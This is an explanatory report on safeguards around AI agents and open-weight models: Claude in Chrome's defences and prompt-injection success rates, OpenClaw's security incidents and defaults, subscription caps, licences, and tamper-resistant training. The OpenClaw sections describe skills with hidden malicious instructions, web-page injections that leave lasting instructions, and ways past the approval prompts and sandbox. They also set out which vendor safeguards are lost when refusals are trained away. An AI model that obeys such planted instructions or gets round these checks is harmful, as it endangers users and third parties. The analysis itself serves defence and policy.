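Chrome has two other defences against hijacking. A separate model, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, approves or rejects each action without reading the web page. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, so an agent buying groceries shouldn't be able to open the user's email if a recipe site hijacks it. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may click and type, but the first version tracked only the second list.

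| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sites | Asks first | Asks before any new site, by default | Asks before highly sensitive ones |
| Purchases | Forbidden in the permissions guide; elsewhere Anthropic has Claude ask first | Asks first | May hand the last step to the user |
| New accounts | Forbidden in the permissions guide | Asks first if this creates a commitment | May hand the step to the user |
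| Passwords | 1Password can fill them in | The user types them into a form hidden from the model | Google's password manager can fill them in, with permission |

### How often prompt injection works

Anthropic hasn't said why it reopened financial sites, but better resistance to prompt injection may be one reason. The attack success rates it has published have fallen a lot, but they come from different tests.

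| Published | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 prepared cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% before the new defences, 11.2% after |
| August 2025 | Four kinds of attack specific to browsers | 35.7% before, 0% after |
| November 2025 | An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, against Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards, 1.4% with new ones |
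| 2026 | An internal test combining techniques known to work, against Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 0.08% |

The 23.6% and 0.08% in this table are not directly comparable. The pilot used prepared cases, while the November attacker tried and combined many techniques. The two tests also used different models. Anthropic's help page doesn't give the number of attempts behind the newest figure or explain whether the attacker could adapt. Easier attacks could account for some of the apparent improvement, or harder attacks could make the improvement look smaller than it is.

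Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In November 2025 Anthropic ran the same attacker against the same model with each set of safeguards, so the drop from 7.6% to 1.4% measures what the new safeguards added.

These percentages are also per attack, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.08%, the chance would be about 8%. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent, and a page that fails once will often keep failing. But they help explain why Anthropic called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

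No attack succeeded against the newest models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on a test that Anthropic first developed around the time of the pilot, even without the extra classifiers. However, an older test is easier to prepare for because developers know its attacks best. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios either. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Browser attacks on Claude have clearly become much harder, but it is too strong to call the problem solved.

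### Blocks set by employers

Companies on Anthropic's business plans can add their own limits. An administrator can block particular sites or limit Claude to those on an allowlist. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. An allowlist is safer for sensitive data because a blocklist covers only the sites somebody thought to include. In organisations that use Anthropic's HIPAA settings, the extension is off by default, and even once it is on, Claude can't open any site until an owner allows it.

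OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes similar site rules, and also describes switches that turn off browser use altogether. But another agent that an employee installs on a personal computer may have no blocklist.

### Websites that refuse agents

A website can also turn agents away, if it can recognise them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically so that sites can confirm they come from ChatGPT. Each site then decides whether to admit them. Claude in Chrome works inside the user's own browser, so it is probably harder to tell apart from the user. Anthropic makes users responsible for respecting a site's rules on automated access. It also bans Claude from bypassing captchas, so a site owner can stop Claude by adding one, as long as Claude obeys the ban.

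Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the customer's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's traffic that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts.

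The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using Perplexity's tool, and that Amazon's hacking claims would probably fail.

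The ruling may not protect agents that are more autonomous or that contact a website from the AI company's own servers, because the judges left open a different result for them. OpenAI's cloud browser contacts sites from OpenAI's servers, though OpenAI has less reason to end up in this kind of dispute because it lets sites refuse its agent. The decision also left Amazon free to argue that Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service.

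Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new shopping and personal assistant, the evening before. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the product.

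Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. People who sent Muse to Amazon began getting a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the store's conditions of use. Amazon didn't need a court order for this, but it had to recognise Muse, and an agent that looks more like an ordinary customer could be harder to stop.

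## OpenClaw and the limits on subscription use

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework that users connect to a closed model such as Claude or to an open-weight model on their own computer. People who use Claude through OpenClaw avoid the limits built into Anthropic's own products, but the limits on Anthropic's servers still apply, including the caps on how much a subscriber can use Claude. In 2026 these caps led to a public dispute over whether a Claude subscription should cover OpenClaw.

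### How it works and how it spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Its central program, the gateway, runs all the time on the user's computer or a rented server. If the user sends it a WhatsApp message asking to move a dentist's appointment, the gateway adds its standing instructions and some notes about the user, then sends everything to the model. The gateway carries out the model's tool requests, such as opening the calendar, and delivers the final answer in WhatsApp.

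According to DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files. One describes the user, one contains rules for the agent's behaviour, and another sets when the agent checks the connected apps, so it can start work without a new message. The agent can edit these files, including its own rules. Users can install *skills*, packages that let the agent do tasks such as sending email or controlling lights. A public directory, ClawHub, has hundreds of skills written by other users.

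Few people noticed OpenClaw until late January 2026, when a post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to it. Apple's Mac Mini sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. The project changed its name twice in three days, first because Anthropic objected that "Clawdbot" sounded too much like Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that 247,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by 2 March.

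Stars measure interest better than use. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days, while The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 copies running in early April. Both figures could be right if most people who installed OpenClaw stopped using it.

### Claude through OpenClaw, limit by limit

Claude Code now has a classifier review risky commands, whereas OpenClaw by default runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX" for a single trusted user, who can turn approvals on. OpenClaw can also use Claude through a copy of Claude Code installed on the same machine, but OpenClaw still controls the approvals, according to its documentation for Anthropic's models.

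Sandboxing is also the user's responsibility. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and without it the agent's commands can reach whatever the gateway can reach.

Claude in Chrome's list of blocked sites applies only within the extension. An OpenClaw agent with a browser can open a pirated-content site unless the user or the site blocks access. The extension's bans on tasks such as buying things carry over only if they come from Claude's training, because OpenClaw supplies its own standing instructions.

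Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's safety classifiers still apply. If a classifier blocks a request that OpenClaw sent with an API key, Anthropic can pass the request to another Claude model, as it does in its own products. If that model also declines, OpenClaw shows an error and doesn't try the next model on the user's list. The user can choose another company's model and ask again.

Trusted access restrictions also still apply to OpenClaw users. OpenClaw's catalogue includes Claude Mythos 5, but only accounts approved by Anthropic can use it. Anthropic can also log OpenClaw's requests, ban the account that sends them, or withdraw a model. When it withdrew Fable in June, OpenClaw users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

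### The same agent with an open-weight model

An OpenClaw user can replace Claude with an open-weight model and keep the same messaging apps, memory and skills. In early 2026, one of OpenClaw's two default models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, was already open-weight. OpenClaw also supported models from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

If the model runs on the user's own hardware, its trained refusals are the only remaining restriction, and the user can train them away or download a copy with the refusals already removed. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, noted in its review of OpenClaw that the software doesn't check the safety training of the model it uses.

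| Limit | Closed model through OpenClaw | Open-weight model on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's permission prompts or automated check | Gone; OpenClaw's approvals are optional | Gone; OpenClaw's approvals are optional |
| The vendor's sandbox | Gone; OpenClaw's sandbox is optional | Gone; OpenClaw's sandbox is optional |
| The vendor's blocked sites and forbidden tasks | Gone, except for what the model learned in training | Gone, except for what the model learned in training |
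| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain until someone trains them away |
| Safety classifiers | Remain | None |
| Trusted access | Remains | None |
| Logs and account bans | Remain | None |
| Recall of the model | Remains possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
| Usage caps | Remain | Only the speed of the hardware |

The table assumes the user has the hardware. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company is still subject to the host's logs, bans and caps.

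With a closed model, OpenClaw mostly removes limits that protect the user. The main limits that protect third parties remain because they run on the provider's servers. One exception is a sandbox that blocks the network, which protects both the user and third parties.

### The security record

MITRE investigated four cases from the ten days after OpenClaw's sudden rise began. On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and could read the passwords and keys for connected services. The next day, researchers demonstrated a skill with hidden malicious instructions. MITRE records more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws that made the skill look trustworthy, so the count is poor evidence of how many people the skill would have fooled without them.

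The third case, on 1 February, was a flaw that let an attacker take over the user's computer after one click on a malicious link. The attacker could also turn off OpenClaw's approval prompts and escape its sandbox, so users who had enabled both were still at risk. On 3 February the security company HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent run a program and leave lasting instructions for later sessions.

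MITRE rates most of the techniques it catalogued as "demonstrated", meaning that researchers had shown them to work. It gives a more serious rating to malicious skills and data theft through the agent's tools, which had already occurred in real attacks. It also found that OpenClaw required no approval before deleting files, using credentials or sending data out. OpenClaw's memory stored text from web pages in the same way as the user's commands, so a stranger's instruction could influence the agent much later.

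The best-known count of publicly reachable OpenClaw copies is from Censys, a company that scans the internet, which found 21,639 on 31 January (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*). Most of these copies still required an access token, so strangers could not necessarily control them. The true number of exposed copies may have been higher, since Censys could only find those that it could scan directly and whose pages used one of the project's earlier names.

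OpenClaw was designed to accept connections only from the user's own computer, and its documentation recommended safer ways to connect from elsewhere. Many users exposed it anyway for convenience. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can prevent this mistake for all its customers, but OpenClaw's developers can't configure other people's machines.

Underhill also describes a skill in which Cisco's researchers found nine security problems, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to an outside server, and someone had manipulated the public directory to put it at the top. This may be the skill from MITRE's second case, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate incidents.

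Anthropic's classifiers would have done little about the exposed control pages or the malicious link, because those weaknesses were in OpenClaw and its settings. Better resistance to prompt injection would help against hidden instructions in web pages and skills. Claude's improvement on this since 2025 benefits OpenClaw users too, though Anthropic's best results also relied on safeguards in its own products.

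### Safeguards that OpenClaw added

OpenClaw now refuses connections from other computers unless the user has set up a working login. It also has a security audit command that checks for risky settings. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the optional sandbox, whose standard version has no network access. While the sandbox is on, OpenClaw rejects the agent's attempts to run individual commands outside it. Claude Code's sandbox is looser in this respect, because by default Claude can ask the user for an exception.

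Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added more safeguards. TechSpot reports that it keeps passwords out of the chat history and away from the model, and shows where a plugin comes from before the user installs it. It can also restrict the agent's file access to one workspace. A one-time approval for an automated task expires if the task's behaviour changes, so approving a daily inbox summary doesn't also approve later changes to what the task does.

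The chip company Nvidia offers an add-on called NemoClaw, which limits the files and network addresses that OpenClaw can reach. The user must approve any address that isn't already allowed. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists GitHub and Telegram among the addresses allowed by default. A hijacked agent could send data out through either, a weakness NemoClaw shares with Claude Code's sandbox.

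The sandbox was still off by default after version 2.0. OpenClaw's maintainers argue that the software is a personal assistant for one trusted person. They don't treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since no framework can make a model immune to manipulation.

Trust in the person who controls the agent is a weaker defence of the default settings, because that person decides who may send the agent commands but not who writes the emails and web pages it reads. OpenClaw's security advice is to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage, yet a new installation lets a manipulated model run any command on the user's computer. The sandbox is probably off by default because it makes the agent less useful. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that people find these agents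 more interesting the more access they have, and that the extra access also makes them more dangerous.

### Rate limits and subscription caps

A *rate limit* restricts how quickly an account can send requests to a model, and it applies even to customers who pay per token. A *subscription cap* restricts how much use a flat monthly fee covers. Most paid Claude plans have one cap that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Use of the chat app, the desktop app and Claude Code counts towards the same caps.

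Anthropic introduced the newer cap, which is weekly, on 28 August 2025 for heavy users of Claude Code and expected it to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*. A subscriber who reaches a cap can wait for it to reset or pay for further use by the token.

A flat fee works when most people use much less than their plan allows. An agent can send requests all day, without the breaks a person takes to sleep and think about the answers. Each request also includes the conversation so far, so a long task sends the same text to the model many times.

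An agent that sends Claude Opus 5.5 a conversation of 100,000 tokens once a minute would send 144 million tokens in a day, which would cost $576 at the standard price of $4 per million. With *prompt caching*, the servers can reuse stored work on text that hasn't changed since the previous request, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for that text. If almost all the text came from the cache, the day would cost about $29. Both figures leave out the model's replies and the cost of storing text in the cache.

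Two frameworks can therefore do the same work at very different costs to Anthropic. VentureBeat explains that Anthropic built Claude Code and Cowork to use the cache as much as possible. A framework that keeps changing the beginning of the conversation loses most of the savings from caching.

### The changes of April and May 2026

Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party frameworks. Anthropic enforced this from the next day, starting with OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid by the token, either through an API key or through "extra usage" on their subscription. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and offered refunds.

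Anthropic wrote in an email to subscribers, quoted in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". The Next Web reported that an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude at API prices, while Anthropic's most expensive personal plan cost $200 a month. These must be extreme cases, because the same article puts a typical task at $0.50 to $2, so even $1,000 would pay for at least 500 tasks in a day.

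Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and OpenClaw was moving to a foundation that OpenAI supported. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to change Anthropic's mind but got only a week's delay. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* adds that he credited Cherny with softening the change. Cherny had contributed code that improved OpenClaw's use of the cache, which made it cheaper for people who now had to pay by the token.

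In May Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover these tools again, but through a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, gave the amounts as $20 for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans, starting on 15 June. The credit would pay for Claude at API prices, so it would buy much less usage than the same sum spent on a subscription. Unused credit would expire each month.

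For some customers this was another cut, because the credit would also have replaced subscription coverage for people who ran Claude Code through another editor or from their own scripts. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes a hostile reaction, with some customers saying they would switch to OpenAI's Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered new business customers two months of Codex for free.

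OpenAI has also let people use a ChatGPT subscription in OpenClaw. By default, OpenClaw now runs OpenAI's models through Codex's software and keeps control of messaging, memory and personality. OpenAI employed OpenClaw's creator and wanted Anthropic's customers, so it had good reasons to be generous. The Decoder doubted that OpenAI could keep its prices if it attracted as much of this traffic as Anthropic had.

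### The position since June

The separate credit never took effect because Anthropic paused it on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits", despite the April change.

In practice, whether a subscription covered a tool's use seemed to depend on how the tool connected to Claude. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes signing in to Claude in July through a framework called Pi, which displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill the use by the token. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, its use through an installed copy of Claude Code counts towards the subscription's ordinary limits.

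Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* suggests a reason for the difference. Subscribers may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, but other developers may not store subscribers' login credentials or use them to send requests on users' behalf. OpenClaw's main subscription route seems to fit this rule because it starts Claude Code, which handles the login. OpenClaw can also save a subscription token itself, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these terms without notice, so the arrangement could end as suddenly as it did in April.

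On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the two Max plans get $100 and $200. Teams get $20 or $100 per seat, up to $500 per team, and Pro subscribers get none. The credits work with an API key, which OpenClaw can use to connect to Claude instead of a subscription. The Max amounts match the May proposal, but these credits add to the subscription's coverage, while the May credit would have replaced part of it.

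Anthropic has loosened its caps in other ways. It raised the weekly cap in Claude Code by 50% from 13 May to 19 August. Saini's (2026) *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* reported a permanent increase from 14 September. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* reported that Anthropic had renamed the $200 plan Ultra and removed its five-hour cap for verified accounts. The weekly cap remains, and Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes a separate weekly cap for Fable on the Max and Ultra plans.

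### Lock-in or strained capacity

The developers have a good objection to Anthropic's explanation. The weekly cap already limited how much of Claude a subscriber could use, whichever tool sent the requests. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could have lowered the cap for everyone or counted uncached text more heavily toward it. Instead it excluded other companies' tools from subscriptions but kept Claude Code covered, even though Claude Code can also run for hours.

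Still, the strain was probably real. Anthropic could offer generous caps because most subscribers didn't reach them, but many more did once they ran agents all day. Lower caps for everyone would have hurt people who used Claude as Anthropic expected. Anthropic had already tightened its five-hour caps at busy times, and it kept selling Claude to OpenClaw users who paid by the token. Cherny's help with caching also makes more sense if cost was the problem, since a company that only wanted to destroy a competitor would hardly make that competitor's product cheaper to run.

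Limited capacity best explains why Anthropic had to act, and its preference for its own products helps explain which uses it restricted. Cherny said that Anthropic was prioritising customers of its own products and API. The 50% increase in May covered only Claude Code, so Anthropic gave at least some of its spare capacity to its own product first. A subscriber who prefers another framework may therefore have to pay much more for the same model, which is a form of lock-in, even if unintended.

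The frequent changes also caused harm of their own. In a Hacker News discussion that Steinberger joined in April, developers complained that they had built their tools relying on assurances in Anthropic employees' tweets and now expected to lose access. Clear rules with several months' notice would have avoided much of this, even at the same prices.

Anthropic gave capacity, not safety, as its reason for the April change, but the change may still have affected safety. Subscribers who returned to Claude Code regained its automated check. Those who paid by the token kept OpenClaw's defaults and were still covered by Anthropic's classifiers. Axios reported that some users, without saying how many, were considering running models on their own computers to escape the caps. Anthropic's classifiers and account bans would not apply there, though a local model in April would have been less capable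 than Claude.

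## Licences and gated downloads for open-weight models

Someone who runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't use the provider's servers, but the model's licence still sets legal limits on its use. Some licences are a few paragraphs long and allow nearly everything. Others forbid long lists of uses or require large companies to ask for permission.

### Permissive licences and Llama's conditions

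The common MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from ordinary software. MIT lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also covers patents and requires people to mark the files they change. Neither forbids any use of a model or treats large companies differently. Z.ai used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and, according to SemiAnalysis, advertised it as having "no regional limits". Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in August. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that this release dropped the user threshold, use policy and redistribution conditions of Meta's Llama licences.

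Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives most people a free licence to use, change and share the model, but they must display "Built with Llama" on products that contain it. If they use Llama to train another AI model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release gets no rights unless Meta chooses to grant them.

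Meta introduced the 700-million-user threshold with Llama 2 in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the same threshold. Meta counts users only at a version's release date, so a company that passes 700 million later can keep using that version.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids uses including warfare, espionage, malware, operating critical infrastructure and removing safety measures. Some of these bans cover legitimate work. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid, which the policy prohibits. Researchers, government agencies and others can ask Meta for an exception.

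The policy also denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This affects European developers more than European users, because a company based elsewhere may build a product on these models and sell it in the EU.

Open-source licences, as most programmers understand the term, don't restrict who may use the software or for what. The OSAI Index (2025), an academic database on the openness of AI models, therefore doesn't count Llama 4's licence as a recognised open licence.

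### Revenue thresholds at Moonshot and Z.ai

Several Chinese developers tightened their licence terms in 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, describes the change at Moonshot AI. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added requirement that very large products display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence, a year later, keeps that rule and adds one for companies that run the model and sell access to it. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use.

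The $20 million threshold includes revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected, a technology blog, called the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies that use Kimi K3 only internally are exempt, as is anyone who gets it through a Moonshot-certified host. The licence requires users to obey the law but does not list forbidden uses.

Z.ai added a similar clause when it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause, which requires a host that earns more than $10 billion over any 12 months, again counting affiliates, to pass "Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rest of the licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence.

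The review clause would be a poorly targeted safety measure. It covers large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already have large security teams, but leaves out small hosts, where a criminal might expect fewer questions. Z.ai may instead want a say over the companies that could sell its model most widely. Brand and Lambert also note that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a small host with a very large investor can't be sure whether the clause applies.

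Tunguz, an investor, summed up the trend in open-weight licences as "open until you scale". Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a $50 million threshold, which Forkast interprets as a way to collect royalties once businesses built on the model have grown. MiniMax M3's licence has both a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses.

Meta released the weights of its large Muse Spark Open model with conditions (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The company's own Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Meta and Z.ai both offer a small model on standard terms and keep more control over the commercial use of their best one.

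| Model | Licence | Who needs permission | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | None |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release; EU developers have no rights to the multimodal models | A long list, including military use and malware |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Only illegal uses |
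| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months | None |

### Gated downloads

Some developers also require people to fill in a form before downloading the weights. On Hugging Face, anyone who wants a gated model must log in, accept the developer's conditions and answer any questions the developer has added. On its form for Llama, Meta has asked for a name, date of birth, country, employer and job title. Developers can review each request themselves or have the site approve all of them automatically.

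Manual review can be an effective check if the reviewer investigates the applicant. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page that recreates Z.ai's sign-up form for security partners, uses it. But an ordinary download form doesn't require an identity document, so an applicant can invent the answers. The form gives the developer a list of names and a record that each person accepted the licence, which is useful in a dispute with a company that answered truthfully.

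A gate also stops working once one approved person reposts the files. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub took down a tool for fetching the leaked files. This made the weights slightly harder to find but did not remove existing copies.

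Later licences made such a leak unnecessary by allowing redistribution. The Llama 3.2 agreement lets anyone who accepts it repost the weights with the agreement and the required notices, without asking the next user to fill in anything. Volunteers and companies routinely post compressed versions, because many users want one that fits on smaller machines. The company Unsloth hosts a converted copy of Muse Spark Open, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under the same licence as the original.

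Such copies spread quickly. By 2 September, about a week after GLM-5.3's release, the main version had 94,403 downloads and converted copies from Unsloth had another 74,544, noze reported. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions. Download counts overstate how many people have the model, since one person or automated system can download it repeatedly.

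Z.ai's main safety check on GLM-5.3 came before it released the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company first offered the model through its own service and held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Unlike a download form, such a delay lets the developer cancel or change the release if the testers find a serious problem.

### Enforcement against companies and against everyone else

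To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible, and have a way to make them stop. All three are fairly easy with a large host, which advertises the model, has a registered address and probably wants the next version too. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, on the day Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot could compare such a list with its own agreements in a few minutes.

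These arrangements can also bring in money. Adebayo (2025) reports in *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* that a copyright lawsuit filing showed Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with companies that hosted Llama.

Hosts can also enforce terms on their own customers. Databricks, which offers Kimi models on its data platform, forbids customers from using them to build competing AI models and can suspend access for anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking its rules. Kimi K3's public licence has no such ban, so a customer who rents Kimi from Databricks is under tighter restrictions than someone who downloads Kimi K3.

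Companies that never resell a model also take licences seriously because their lawyers and customers do. Futurum Group argues that device makers and software vendors won't build a product on a licence with conditions. In its advice on GLM-5.3, noze concludes that the $10 billion clause won't affect a normal Italian company but suggests recording it in the company's compliance register anyway.

An anonymous user has much less reason to care about the licence terms. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people do with a Llama model they have downloaded, so it depends on others to report violations to an email address in its use policy. If Meta learns of a breach, it can end the person's licence, which obliges them to delete the model, but it can't check whether they have.

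The licences may also have less legal force than their wording suggests. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since they are produced by a training process rather than a human author. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only people who agreed to it as a contract, and someone who got a reposted copy could argue that they never agreed. There is no well-known case of Meta, Moonshot or Z.ai suing a user for breaking one of these licences, so courts have had little chance to settle the question.

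The best-known breach involved the Chinese military. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) described ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering and processing military intelligence. Researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built it from an early Llama model and revealed this themselves in a published paper. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not stop the researchers by closing an account or switching off a server.

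Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta's ban on military use had therefore mostly restrained armed forces that were willing to follow the licence. ChatBIT seems to have been a modest research project, so the case is better evidence about enforcement than about military danger.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Llama 4's use policy forbids users from removing the safeguards trained into the model, but they still can, and the ban has the same enforcement problem as the rest of the policy. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. TechInformed reported that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

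Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attempts to undo its protections, and the protections lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. But Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that fairly small changes to the test could make the protection fail. A defender has to anticipate every way of retraining the model, because an attacker can keep trying until one works.

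A more promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with texts about dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, far more than the earlier methods had withstood, and performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably suffer.

These were small models, however, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. That is a serious gap for an agent with a search tool, which can look up some of what its developer left out. The method also helps most where the danger lies in specialised facts, and would be harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, for example, the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

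### China's draft export controls

Governments can act before a model's release, while a known company still controls the only copy. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs.

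The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not apply to the published weights of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Exports through open-source releases would follow a simplified licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The list was still a draft in October. Its effect on open weights will depend on which models the final version restricts and how readily the ministry grants licences. Quick approval may change little, but slow or uncertain approval would give a Chinese developer a reason to keep its best model on its own servers and offer it through an API, which the draft does not restrict.

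Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a use policy, since the ministry would deal with a few Chinese companies rather than everyone who downloads a model. It could also affect the rest of the world more than any licence clause, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

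## How soon open-weight models match restricted cyber capabilities

A licence can't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model from attacking other people's computers with it. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos therefore keep this level of hacking ability from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. That seems to have taken less than five months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026, and the model's results at writing exploits were close to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted since 7 April.

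### How to calculate a capability lag

To calculate a lag, testers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and to several older closed models. They find the closed model with the most similar results and measure the time between the two release dates.

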